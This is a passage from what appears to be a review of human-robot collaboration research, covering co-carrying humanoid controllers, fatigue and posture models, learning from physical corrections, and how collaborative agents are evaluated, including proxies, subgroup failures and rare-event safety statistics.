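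On the real robot, Du and colleagues tested objects that included an 8-kilogram box, an 11-kilogram stretcher and a 20-kilogram cart. COLA reduced the height difference between the two ends of the load by about three-quarters relative to the comparison controller. They don't report how many people carried objects with the robot. The 23 participants in their user study watched videos online and rated them from 1 to 5, without carrying anything themselves. COLA averaged 3.96 for both smoothness and height tracking, and the better of two comparison controllers averaged 3.09 for both. COLA's movement therefore looked smoother to observers, but they couldn't feel how heavy the load was.

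COLA's robot follows a pull on its hand but braces against a push on its torso, which keeps it upright if someone bumps into it. Bracing could be dangerous if the robot had pinned a person against a wall, because most people would push on its chest to get free.

#### Learning from pairs of people

Bethala, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *H2-COMPACT*, used the same model of humanoid but added force sensors at its wrists. Instead of using a simulated carrier, they recorded two people holding a box, one of them blindfolded so that they had to follow by touch alone. One network learned to predict the follower's walking speed and direction from the forces the follower felt. A separate network, trained in simulation with loads of up to 3 kilograms, moves the robot's legs to match.

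The robot performed about as well as a blindfolded human follower in completion time, path, speed matching and force. This is a fair comparison for a robot that relies on touch, but people who can see usually do better. The training data consisted of 96 recordings: eight movements, each repeated three times with each of four loads. If every pair did the full set, all the recordings came from one pair, so the robot may have learned one leader's way of pulling.

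#### Practising with a partner that adapts

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Contracts for Plug-Compatible Human-Humanoid Collaboration*, tested whether the choice of simulated partner matters for a physical robot. They trained one version of their humanoid's coordination network with a scripted carrier, and the other with a carrier controlled by a second network that learned at the same time. In the real trials, a person replaced the simulated partner, and a motion-capture system supplied the person's position, speed and posture in the same form the network had received in simulation.

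| Task | Successes after training with a scripted partner | Successes after training with an adaptive partner |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object into position | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Carrying through confined spaces | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Handling a very long object | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Five trials per task are too few for firm conclusions. Across the two harder tasks, the adaptive version succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the scripted version in 4 of 10. If the training partner made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 3 per cent of the time. In nine simulated scenarios, three adaptive versions had average success rates of 77 to 82 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the scripted version.

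In Overcooked, agents that trained only with one another often coordinated badly with people. Joint training may work better here because a rigid load leaves less room for conventions that only the training partners share. Both carriers follow the same planned path for the load, and any difference in how one moves immediately affects the other. But the network gets no measurement of the force the person exerts, so it cannot distinguish between two people who walk the same way, even if one is close to dropping the load.

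### Robots that respond to fatigue and posture

A robot that can estimate how tired someone is can take over more of the work before they reach their limit. Peternel, Tsagarakis and Ajoudani published an early method for this in 2017. It is one of several that change a robot's compliance during the work in response to signals from the person, such as muscle activity. In 2019, Peternel and colleagues followed it with a method for managing fatigue in selected muscles.

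Such a method needs a measure of effort and a model of how effort adds up. Dividing the reading from a muscle sensor by the reading at full strength gives an effort $a$ between 0 and 1. In a simple model, fatigue $V$ then grows from 0 towards 1:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{a}{C}\,(1 - V)$$

$C$ is the muscle's endurance in seconds. At 30 per cent effort with an endurance of 60 seconds, fatigue reaches 0.5 after 139 seconds, and the robot could take over at that point. Someone with half that endurance would have reached 0.75 by then. The robot therefore has to measure endurance for each person, and ideally for each muscle, or it will help the people who tire fastest too late.

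Another approach estimates the load on the joints from posture. Someone who holds 10 kilograms half a metre in front of their shoulders puts a total torque of about 49 newton-metres on them, not counting the torque from the weight of the arms. Holding the load at 25 centimetres halves this. The robot can calculate the torque without attaching anything to the skin, but it has to know the load's weight and how much of it the person is holding.

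Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, concentrate on posture alone. They start from a checklist that ergonomists use to score arm positions and turn it into a distance that a robot can calculate continuously:

$$f(q) = \min_{q' \in \Omega} \lVert w\,(q - q') \rVert$$

Here $q$ is the set of angles of the person's shoulder and elbow, $\Omega$ is the set of comfortable positions, and $w$ weights the joints by risk. In the experiments, the elbow counted twice as much as each shoulder angle. If one shoulder angle and the elbow are each 0.5 radians from the nearest comfortable position, the distance is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.12$. Correcting only the shoulder reduces it to 1.0, while correcting only the elbow reduces it to 0.5, so the robot mainly guides the elbow. In a simple simulated example, the method planned a path in 1.5 milliseconds,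 which is fast enough to use while someone is moving, unlike the 15 seconds an earlier ergonomic planner took.

Li and colleagues tested the planner on a two-armed robot. In one task, the robot held a workpiece while a person drilled into it, and moved the workpiece so that the person's arm followed a more comfortable path. In the other, the robot and a person carried a large object together. The average posture score was better than with a planner that took the shortest path, by 3.1 to 10.3 per cent for three people drilling and by 0.7 to 5.6 per cent for two people carrying. The planner aims for postures that score well, so some improvement was to be expected. Muscle sensors, a more independent check, showed less activity in most of the muscles measured.

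Both planners used the same start and target points for the drilling. The comparison therefore mainly covers the few seconds of movement before the drilling, although a worker is more likely to get tired during the drilling. The planner also doesn't respond to fatigue, because the muscle readings were used only to evaluate the planner. The experiments used one comfortable posture for everybody. A person with a stiff shoulder might be unable to reach it, so the robot would need data on that person's range of movement before guiding their arm.

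### What a push means

In the admittance controllers above, a push changes the robot's movement but not its goal. If someone pushes the robot's arm down because it is carrying a full cup too high, they will have to push again on the next trip. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed treating the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. The robot compares the path it had planned with the path after the push, then adjusts the cost it gives to each feature of a path:

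$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\left[\Phi(\xi_{\text{pushed}}) - \Phi(\xi_{\text{planned}})\right]$$

$\Phi$ lists the features of a path, such as its height above the table, $\theta$ gives the penalty per unit of each feature, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the penalty for height starts at 0, $\eta$ is 5, and the person pushes the cup down from 60 to 40 centimetres, the new penalty is $0 - 5 \times (0.4 - 0.6) = 1$ per metre, so the robot will carry the cup lower from then on.

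People rarely change only one thing when they push a robot's arm. If a push meant to change something else also brings the arm 5 centimetres closer to the person, the robot will infer that the person likes it close. The group's 2018 follow-up therefore updates only one feature for each correction.

A preference is only one of several possible meanings of a push.

| Meaning | The robot's response | What happens if this is wrong |
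|---|---|---|
| A command | Moves while the push lasts | An accidental bump moves the load |
| A disturbance | Braces or returns to its path | The robot resists someone who needs it to move |
| A preference | Changes its plan for later trips as well | The robot learns a habit from a stumble |
| A physical limit | Takes more of the load | The person gets help they don't want |
| A safety constraint | Keeps out of that area | The robot avoids a place that is safe |

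The force alone often fits several rows. If a person pushes a load down because they are tired, a robot can mistake this temporary limit for a preference, as with the boxes on the middle shelf in the second section, and still carry loads low the next morning. To tell the two apart, researchers could have the same person repeat a route when rested and when tired. A preference should appear both times, while a limit caused by fatigue should appear only when the person is tired.

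### Learning a task together

The robots described so far had done most or all of their learning before they worked with a person. In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020) had a person and a robot learn a game together. A robot arm holds a tray with a ball on it, which the pair must roll through a gap and into a hole within 40 seconds. The person controls the tray's tilt in one direction by tilting a small hand-held tray, and a reinforcement-learning agent controls the tilt in the other, so neither can win alone. The agent loses one point for each 0.2-second step and gains ten when the ball reaches the hole.

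In a pilot study, ten people each trained a new agent for 15 games, then played ten games with that agent and ten with a human expert. Five did about as well with the agent as with the expert, and the other five did worse with the agent. Those who did worse had reached the hole at most once in the first 500 steps. The agent has no information about where the hole is until the ball falls in, so a few early successes can greatly affect what it learns.

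In the main experiment, seven people played 80 games each, starting with a partly trained agent. This took less than an hour of play. Each person then played with their own agent and with four agents that other people had trained, without knowing which was which. Three people did consistently well with their own agent, two did moderately well and two did badly.

Shafti and colleagues also compared how the agents would act in about 1.3 million situations. People generally did better with agents that resembled their own, which the researchers take as evidence that each agent had adapted to its partner. This may be partly because good agents resemble one another and everybody does better with a good agent. However, an agent from the pilot study worked poorly for the three most successful players and fairly well for three of the others, who did better with it than with their own agents. If agents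 differed only in quality, the best players should not have had more trouble with it than the others.

Learning together can therefore produce a partner that suits one person, but it can also leave someone with a bad partner after 80 games. One of the two people who did badly with their own agent matched the experiment's best scores when playing with someone else's agent. A robot could check whether it is a bad partner by occasionally trying a policy learned with another person.

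In *Human-Aware Design for Transferring Knowledge During Human-AI Co-Learning*, Koutrintzes, Spatharis and Dagioglou study how to pass on what a good human-AI pair has learned, using an on-screen version of the game with keyboard controls. Two experts, each with at least 100 hours of play, trained agents from scratch. The experts then trained other agents that had first learned from a mixture of both experts' games. The researchers plan to give such agents to beginners so that the beginners need less practice.

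It is hard to decide when to stop the experts' training, because an agent that has reached its best score may have settled into its expert's habits and be less able to adapt to a beginner. Koutrintzes and colleagues suggest keeping some variety in what the agent passes on, even if this lowers the score at first. The study covers only the experts' side, so it doesn't show whether beginners benefit. This kind of research takes a lot of people's time, because every change to the agent's settings needs new games with a person.

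### When to ask for feedback

People can also teach a robot by telling it whether it did well. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the robot should ask for feedback or wait for people to offer it. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates that a humanoid robot delivered, while two other robots moved around in the background. They gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to rate whether the humanoid had kept enough distance. One group answered a prompt after every third crate, while the other opened the feedback window whenever they wanted.

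People who received prompts gave an average of 9.2 answers each, compared with 5.2 for those who did not, and reported no greater mental effort. But 93 per cent of their answers were positive, compared with 78 per cent in the other group. Unprompted answers also agreed much better with how safe people later said they had felt. Someone who felt uneasy when the robot passed too close may have had nothing to complain about by the time the prompt appeared, just after a successful delivery.

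Like unprompted feedback, a push has the advantage of coming when something is wrong. But as with the stop button described earlier, silence doesn't always mean approval. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four more people for giving no feedback. The robot in the experiment followed a fixed navigation program, so the study compares the quality of the answers but doesn't show that a robot would learn more from them.

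### Who took part

| Trial | People | Who they were | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Mavrogiannis | 6 | Members of the research group | Carried a light container with a robot |
| Du and colleagues (COLA) | 23 | Online raters | Watched videos |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Pushed and carried objects with a humanoid |
| Li and colleagues | 3 drilling, 2 carrying | Not stated | Worked on or carried an object that a robot held |
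| Shafti and colleagues | 10, then 7 | The seven were new to the game | Tilted a hand-held tray, without touching the robot |
| Koutrintzes and colleagues | 2 | Expert players | Played on a screen |
| Coroiu and colleagues | 44 | People recruited within a German research institute, aged 25 to 63 | Sorted virtual crates |

Apart from the unstated number who worked with the humanoids, only the six people who carried the container and the few in Li and colleagues' trials are known to have shared an object with a physical robot. No participant in any of the trials was reported to have limited strength or mobility. Small samples are normal in this field. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of robots that learn from human feedback. They list ten with fewer than 25 participants and five larger ones, and note that the larger studies didn't recruit the robots' intended users.

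Leaving out weaker people matters because some settings assume a certain strength. Yang and Mavrogiannis's controller ignores forces below 5 newtons, and COLA starts to follow a pull only above about 15 newtons, the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag. Most healthy adults would hardly notice either threshold. Someone with a muscle disease who can comfortably pull with at most 10 newtons could steer the first robot but not get the second to move.

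## How well the measures of collaboration agree

Researchers can judge an AI partner by what the team achieves, how smoothly the two work together, or how hard the person finds the collaboration. A partner can do well on one measure and badly on another, so which partner looks best can depend on the measure used.

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | Soups served, objects moved or time taken | Who did the work, and how tired it made them |
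| Waiting time | How long each partner stands idle | Whether the person is resting or stuck |
| Force alignment | Whether both push in the same direction | How hard each one pushes |
| Collisions | How often the partners bump into each other | How hard, unless a sensor records the force |
| Human effort | Force, mechanical work or muscle activity | Mental strain; mechanical work also leaves out holding a load still |
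| Fluency | How well the partners' actions fit together in time | Whether the work is safe or fairly shared |
| Workload | How demanding the person found the task | Whether it felt easy because the person gave up |
| Trust and adaptability ratings | What the person thinks of the partner | Whether the partner deserves it |

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate the mental demand, physical demand and time pressure of a task, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. *Help or Hindrance* (2025), a study of robot communication in teams, reports the six ratings separately. Averaging them can hide an increase in physical demand. If it rises from 30 to 60 on a 100-point scale while the other five ratings stay at 30, the average rises only to 35.

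A common definition of trust is a person's belief that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. More trust isn't always better. For example, someone who trusts a robot to hold a load it is about to drop would be safer trusting it less.

### Two robots that finish together

Suppose a person lifts a 20-kilogram table onto a platform 80 centimetres high with help from one of two robots. The first robot would take half the weight, and the second would take a fifth.

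| Measure | Robot that takes half | Robot that takes a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 s | 10 s |
| Waiting time | 0 s | 0 s |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Force alignment along the lift | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on the person | 10 kg | 16 kg |
| Person's lifting work | 78 J | 126 J |

The first four rows are identical because the person is strong enough to make up for the second robot. Someone who can lift only 12 kilograms could work with the first robot but not the second.

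People can cover for a poor partner in games too. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, point out that one player in Overcooked can earn a high team score while the other does nothing. They therefore count how often one player's action makes the other's possible, such as putting down an onion that the other picks up. They exclude exchanges that don't contribute to the goal or that just pass the onion back and forth. They paired leading agents with cloned players and with people, and found few such exchanges even in teams with high scores. But a low count isn't always a fault, because two cooks who each make their own soup may be working together well. The count also doesn't measure how hard each action was, so it wouldn't distinguish between the two lifting robots.

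### Timing and the feeling of fluency

Guy Hoffman, who studies human-robot interaction, described fluency as the "coordinated meshing of joint activities" in a well-synchronised team. In 2019 he set out four ways to measure it: the person's idle time, the robot's idle time, the time when both are active, and functional delay. Functional delay is the time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's, and it is negative if the second partner starts before the first has finished.

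Hoffman tested these measures by having people watch a simulated team and rate its fluency. The ratings were related to functional delay and the human teammate's idle time, but not significantly to the other two measures. Viewers tended to give higher ratings when the human teammate was idle for longer, perhaps because they saw the idle time as a chance to rest.

Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a real robot arm in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (2023). They made five sets of videos with different timings, and about 50 people rated each set on eight statements. In 33 of the 40 comparisons, the evidence favoured no difference between the videos. The clearest exception was that viewers found the team more fluent when both partners were active for 49 per cent of the task instead of 28 per cent. Changing that measure had made no significant difference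 in Hoffman's test.

The small differences between the videos may explain some of these results. In the set that varied the person's idle time, idle time ranged only from 73 to 86 per cent of the task. The viewers also weren't doing the work, and a delay that looks harmless on video may feel different to someone holding up a table.

### Scores and preferences

The best-known disagreement between scores and preferences comes from Hanabi, the cooperative card game mentioned in the first section. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and use a limited supply of hints to score up to 25 points together. They take turns, so the game doesn't test real-time coordination, but it shows whether people like the partners they score well with.

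*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which 29 people played three games with each of two agents. SmartBot followed hand-written rules, while Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning and was meant to work with unfamiliar partners. The scores did not differ significantly ($p = 0.71$), but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it easier to understand. The three participants who scored 24 in a game with Other-Play all gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them scored a total of 70 points with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

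The 19 experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Neither agent was clearly better on mental workload, but participants' comments showed that those who reported a low workload with Other-Play had often given up trying to cooperate with it.

The group's follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), had 241 participants and eight agents. It found a correlation of 0.35 between the team's score and the person's rating of the teamwork. Without an agent that played at random, the correlation was only 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Some learned agents, trained by a method called off-belief learning, were among the highest rated, so people don't simply dislike learned agents.

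Participants could also press a button to mark a move as questionable. In 43 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after the AI had played a card, the AI already had enough information to know that the card wouldn't fit. Obvious blunders therefore seem to matter a great deal, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper estimates that a one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards a card known to be playable lowers the 35-point rating by 9 points. But in games between AIs, no agent except the random player discarded such cards more than about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the estimate goes beyond the data.

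Scores and preferences can also differ in physical tasks. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (Graves, Kong and colleagues, 2026), 16 pairs of people used two remote-controlled humanoids to lift and turn over a crate. The operators either felt vibrations in a glove or heard sounds when the robot's fingers touched something. All 32 operators ranked the vibrations as more effective than the sounds, but the researchers detected no difference in completion time, failures or workload. The trial could reliably detect only differences in completion time of about 45 per cent or more, so the vibrations may still have helped.

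In *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026), showing operators how stiffly a remote robot would respond made them significantly faster at lifting, but they didn't rate the workload as lower. Ratings can reflect a larger physical difference. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants reported significantly more physical effort without a robot's help than in one of the two conditions with it.

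In some trials, scores and ratings agree. People scored higher with CECP and rated it more adaptable, and *ZSC-Eval* found that people's rankings of agents generally matched the scores. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, participants' ratings of the steering agent were also broadly favourable. But people may partly be rating the result. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants who won a game with an AI teammate rated team cohesion 2.82 on average, compared with 1.94 for those who lost or drew.

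Better questionnaires could help to separate people's views of the partner from the result. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used data from 409 people to develop scales for how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team. Even a well-tested questionnaire can't measure physical load, such as how many kilograms the person was holding.

### Programs that stand in for people

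Trials with people are slow and hard to repeat exactly, so many researchers test agents with human proxies instead. The most careful attempt to build such proxies is *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), which also uses Hanabi. The researchers started with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online community and built two proxies for each version of the game.

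They first used behaviour cloning to train a starting policy, $\pi_{BC}$, for each proxy. The two-player clones scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of games with their own copies, and the three-player clones in 76 and 66 per cent. The researchers then improved each clone by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from human play:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{BC} \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{proxy}}\right)$$

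$L_{\text{RL}}$ falls as the proxy gets better at the game, and the KL divergence grows as its choices become less like the clone's. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between skill and imitation. After this training, each of the four proxies scored zero in less than 0.4 per cent of games.

The researchers checked in three ways that the proxies still played like people:

1. They paired the proxies with the original clones, and found that the two usually played well together.
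2. They tested whether the proxies could predict human moves in games left out of the training data. The two-player proxies were right 63 per cent of the time, a little less often than the clones.
3. They compared habits. The two-player proxies gave a hint on 45 and 48 per cent of the turns when they could, compared with 47 per cent for people.

All these checks compare the proxies with recordings or with clones made from them. None shows that an agent that does well with a proxy will do well with a person, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that the ultimate validation requires playing directly with people. The recorded players also shared a set of conventions, so an agent might do badly with the proxies but well with beginners.

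Some indirect evidence suggests that scores with the proxies agree with people's ratings. An off-belief agent averaged 21.0 points with the two-player proxies, the best result among the methods in the main comparison, and Other-Play averaged 13.9. People in the 2025 Hanabi trial also rated off-belief agents highly and a version of Other-Play poorly.

The researchers keep the proxies on their own server so that developers can't train on them. Each team registers in advance and gets 1,000 games.

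#### Covering more kinds of partner

*ZSC-Eval* creates test partners without human recordings. It gives simulated players hidden preferences, as Yu and colleagues did, then selects players who need different responses from a partner. It also adjusts for how good each partner is. If $\pi_k$ is a test partner and $\text{BR}(\pi_k)$ is an agent trained specifically to work with it, the tested agent $\pi$ scores

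$$\frac{J(\pi, \pi_k)}{J(\text{BR}(\pi_k), \pi_k)}$$

The adjusted score is the team's score divided by the score the partner could have reached, so a team score of 60 becomes 0.75 if the partner could have reached 80 and 0.30 if the partner could have reached 200. After this adjustment, existing agents did relatively worse with expert partners, which may not be apparent from raw scores.

The researchers used three measures to rank five training methods, then compared each ranking with one from a trial with people. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, ZSC-Eval exactly matched the ranking from the trial. The ranking from a cloned human proxy had a rank correlation of 0.6 with the trial, and the ranking from partners trained by self-play had 0.1. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, ZSC-Eval and the cloned proxy both reached 0.9. These results are encouraging, but they cover only five methods in two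 kitchens.

The summary score averages only the middle half of the results, which is a weakness for safety. An agent that fails completely with a fifth of its partners can therefore get the same score as one that does passably with them.

Robustness tests are designed to detect such failures. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) wrote short tests for Overcooked in which the right response is obvious. In one, the partner stops moving, as if away from the keyboard, and the agent has to take over. In another, the agent is blocking someone who is carrying soup and has to step aside. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 per cent, while a hand-designed planning program scored between 75 and 95 per cent on the three types of test.

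The test results and the average reward sometimes disagreed. Starting training games from situations in human recordings improved the test results but left the average reward the same or lower. A developer who looked only at the average would have rejected the change. But passing every test would show only that an agent can handle the situations someone thought to test.

#### What a proxy can't show

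Most proxies can react to their partner within a game but don't learn from one game to the next, which can make results with proxies too high or too low. Carroll and colleagues' human-trained agent had a larger lead with a proxy than with people. In contrast, both agents in *Moving Out* scored higher with people than with unseen simulated partners.

A proxy may also lack human reactions such as fatigue after lifting many tables, wariness after the robot bumps into it, or back pain that makes a person stop. Researchers could program these reactions, but the test would then show how the robot copes with their assumptions about people. They would still need measurements of people to check those assumptions.

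### Who the average leaves out

Two agents with nearly the same average score can behave very differently. In the two-player Hanabi challenge, where three mistakes end a game with a score of zero, FCP averaged 14.0 points and Other-Play 13.9, but their medians were 16 and 19. Other-Play did better in a typical game, so to average about the same it must have failed badly more often.

Failures are more serious if they always happen to the same people. Suppose 100 people each carry ten loads with each of two robots, and researchers record the share of carries that succeed.

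| | People | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can lift more than 20 kg | 80 | 95% | 85% |
| Can lift 10 to 20 kg | 15 | 80% | 85% |
| Can lift less than 10 kg | 5 | 20% | 80% |
| Mean of all 100 | 100 | 89% | 85% |
| Worst individual result | 1 | 0% | 50% |

Robot A has the better mean, although it is nearly useless to the weakest five people. The worst individual result reveals a problem but not its cause, because it depends partly on luck. Even if a robot succeeded 85 per cent of the time with everybody, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one person in 100 had five or fewer successes in ten attempts. The results by group show that Robot A's failures are related to the person's strength.

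Researchers can report results for a group only if the trial includes people from it. If 5 per cent of users can lift less than 10 kilograms, a random sample of 20 people has a 36 per cent chance of including none of them. Researchers therefore need to recruit weaker people deliberately, and enough of them to distinguish a pattern across the group from one person's poor performance. They also need to choose the groups before looking at the results, because a search through enough groups will usually find one that did badly by chance.

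### When nothing goes wrong

A trial without injuries doesn't show that the risk is zero. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of causing harm, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

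The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This rule of three gives the limits stated earlier for 36 collision-free carries and 10,000 hours without an injury.

A robot that injures its partner once in 1,000 carries would have a 74 per cent chance of completing a 300-carry trial without an injury. In a warehouse where it makes 20 carries a day, it would injure someone about every 50 working days. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the injury rate is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 carries without an injury.

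Repeated attempts by the same person are usually not independent. In the ContactRL trial, none of the 360 handovers to 12 people exceeded the 50-newton limit. If every handover were an independent sample, the upper bound on the rate of exceeding the limit would be about 0.8 per cent. But if the danger depends mainly on the person, for example on how suddenly they move their hand, the trial is closer to 12 samples than to 360, and its result is compatible with up to 22 per cent of people being at risk. Another 30 handovers with each of the same 12 people would hardly lower that figure.

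Knott and colleagues similarly point out that a trial of reasonable size will probably never include some unusual situations that a large number of users will eventually meet. Developers of a carrying robot could stage some of these situations with a weighted dummy, for instance by making it drop its end of the table or stop suddenly in a doorway. These tests would show how the robot reacts, but developers would need records from everyday use to learn how often people do these things.
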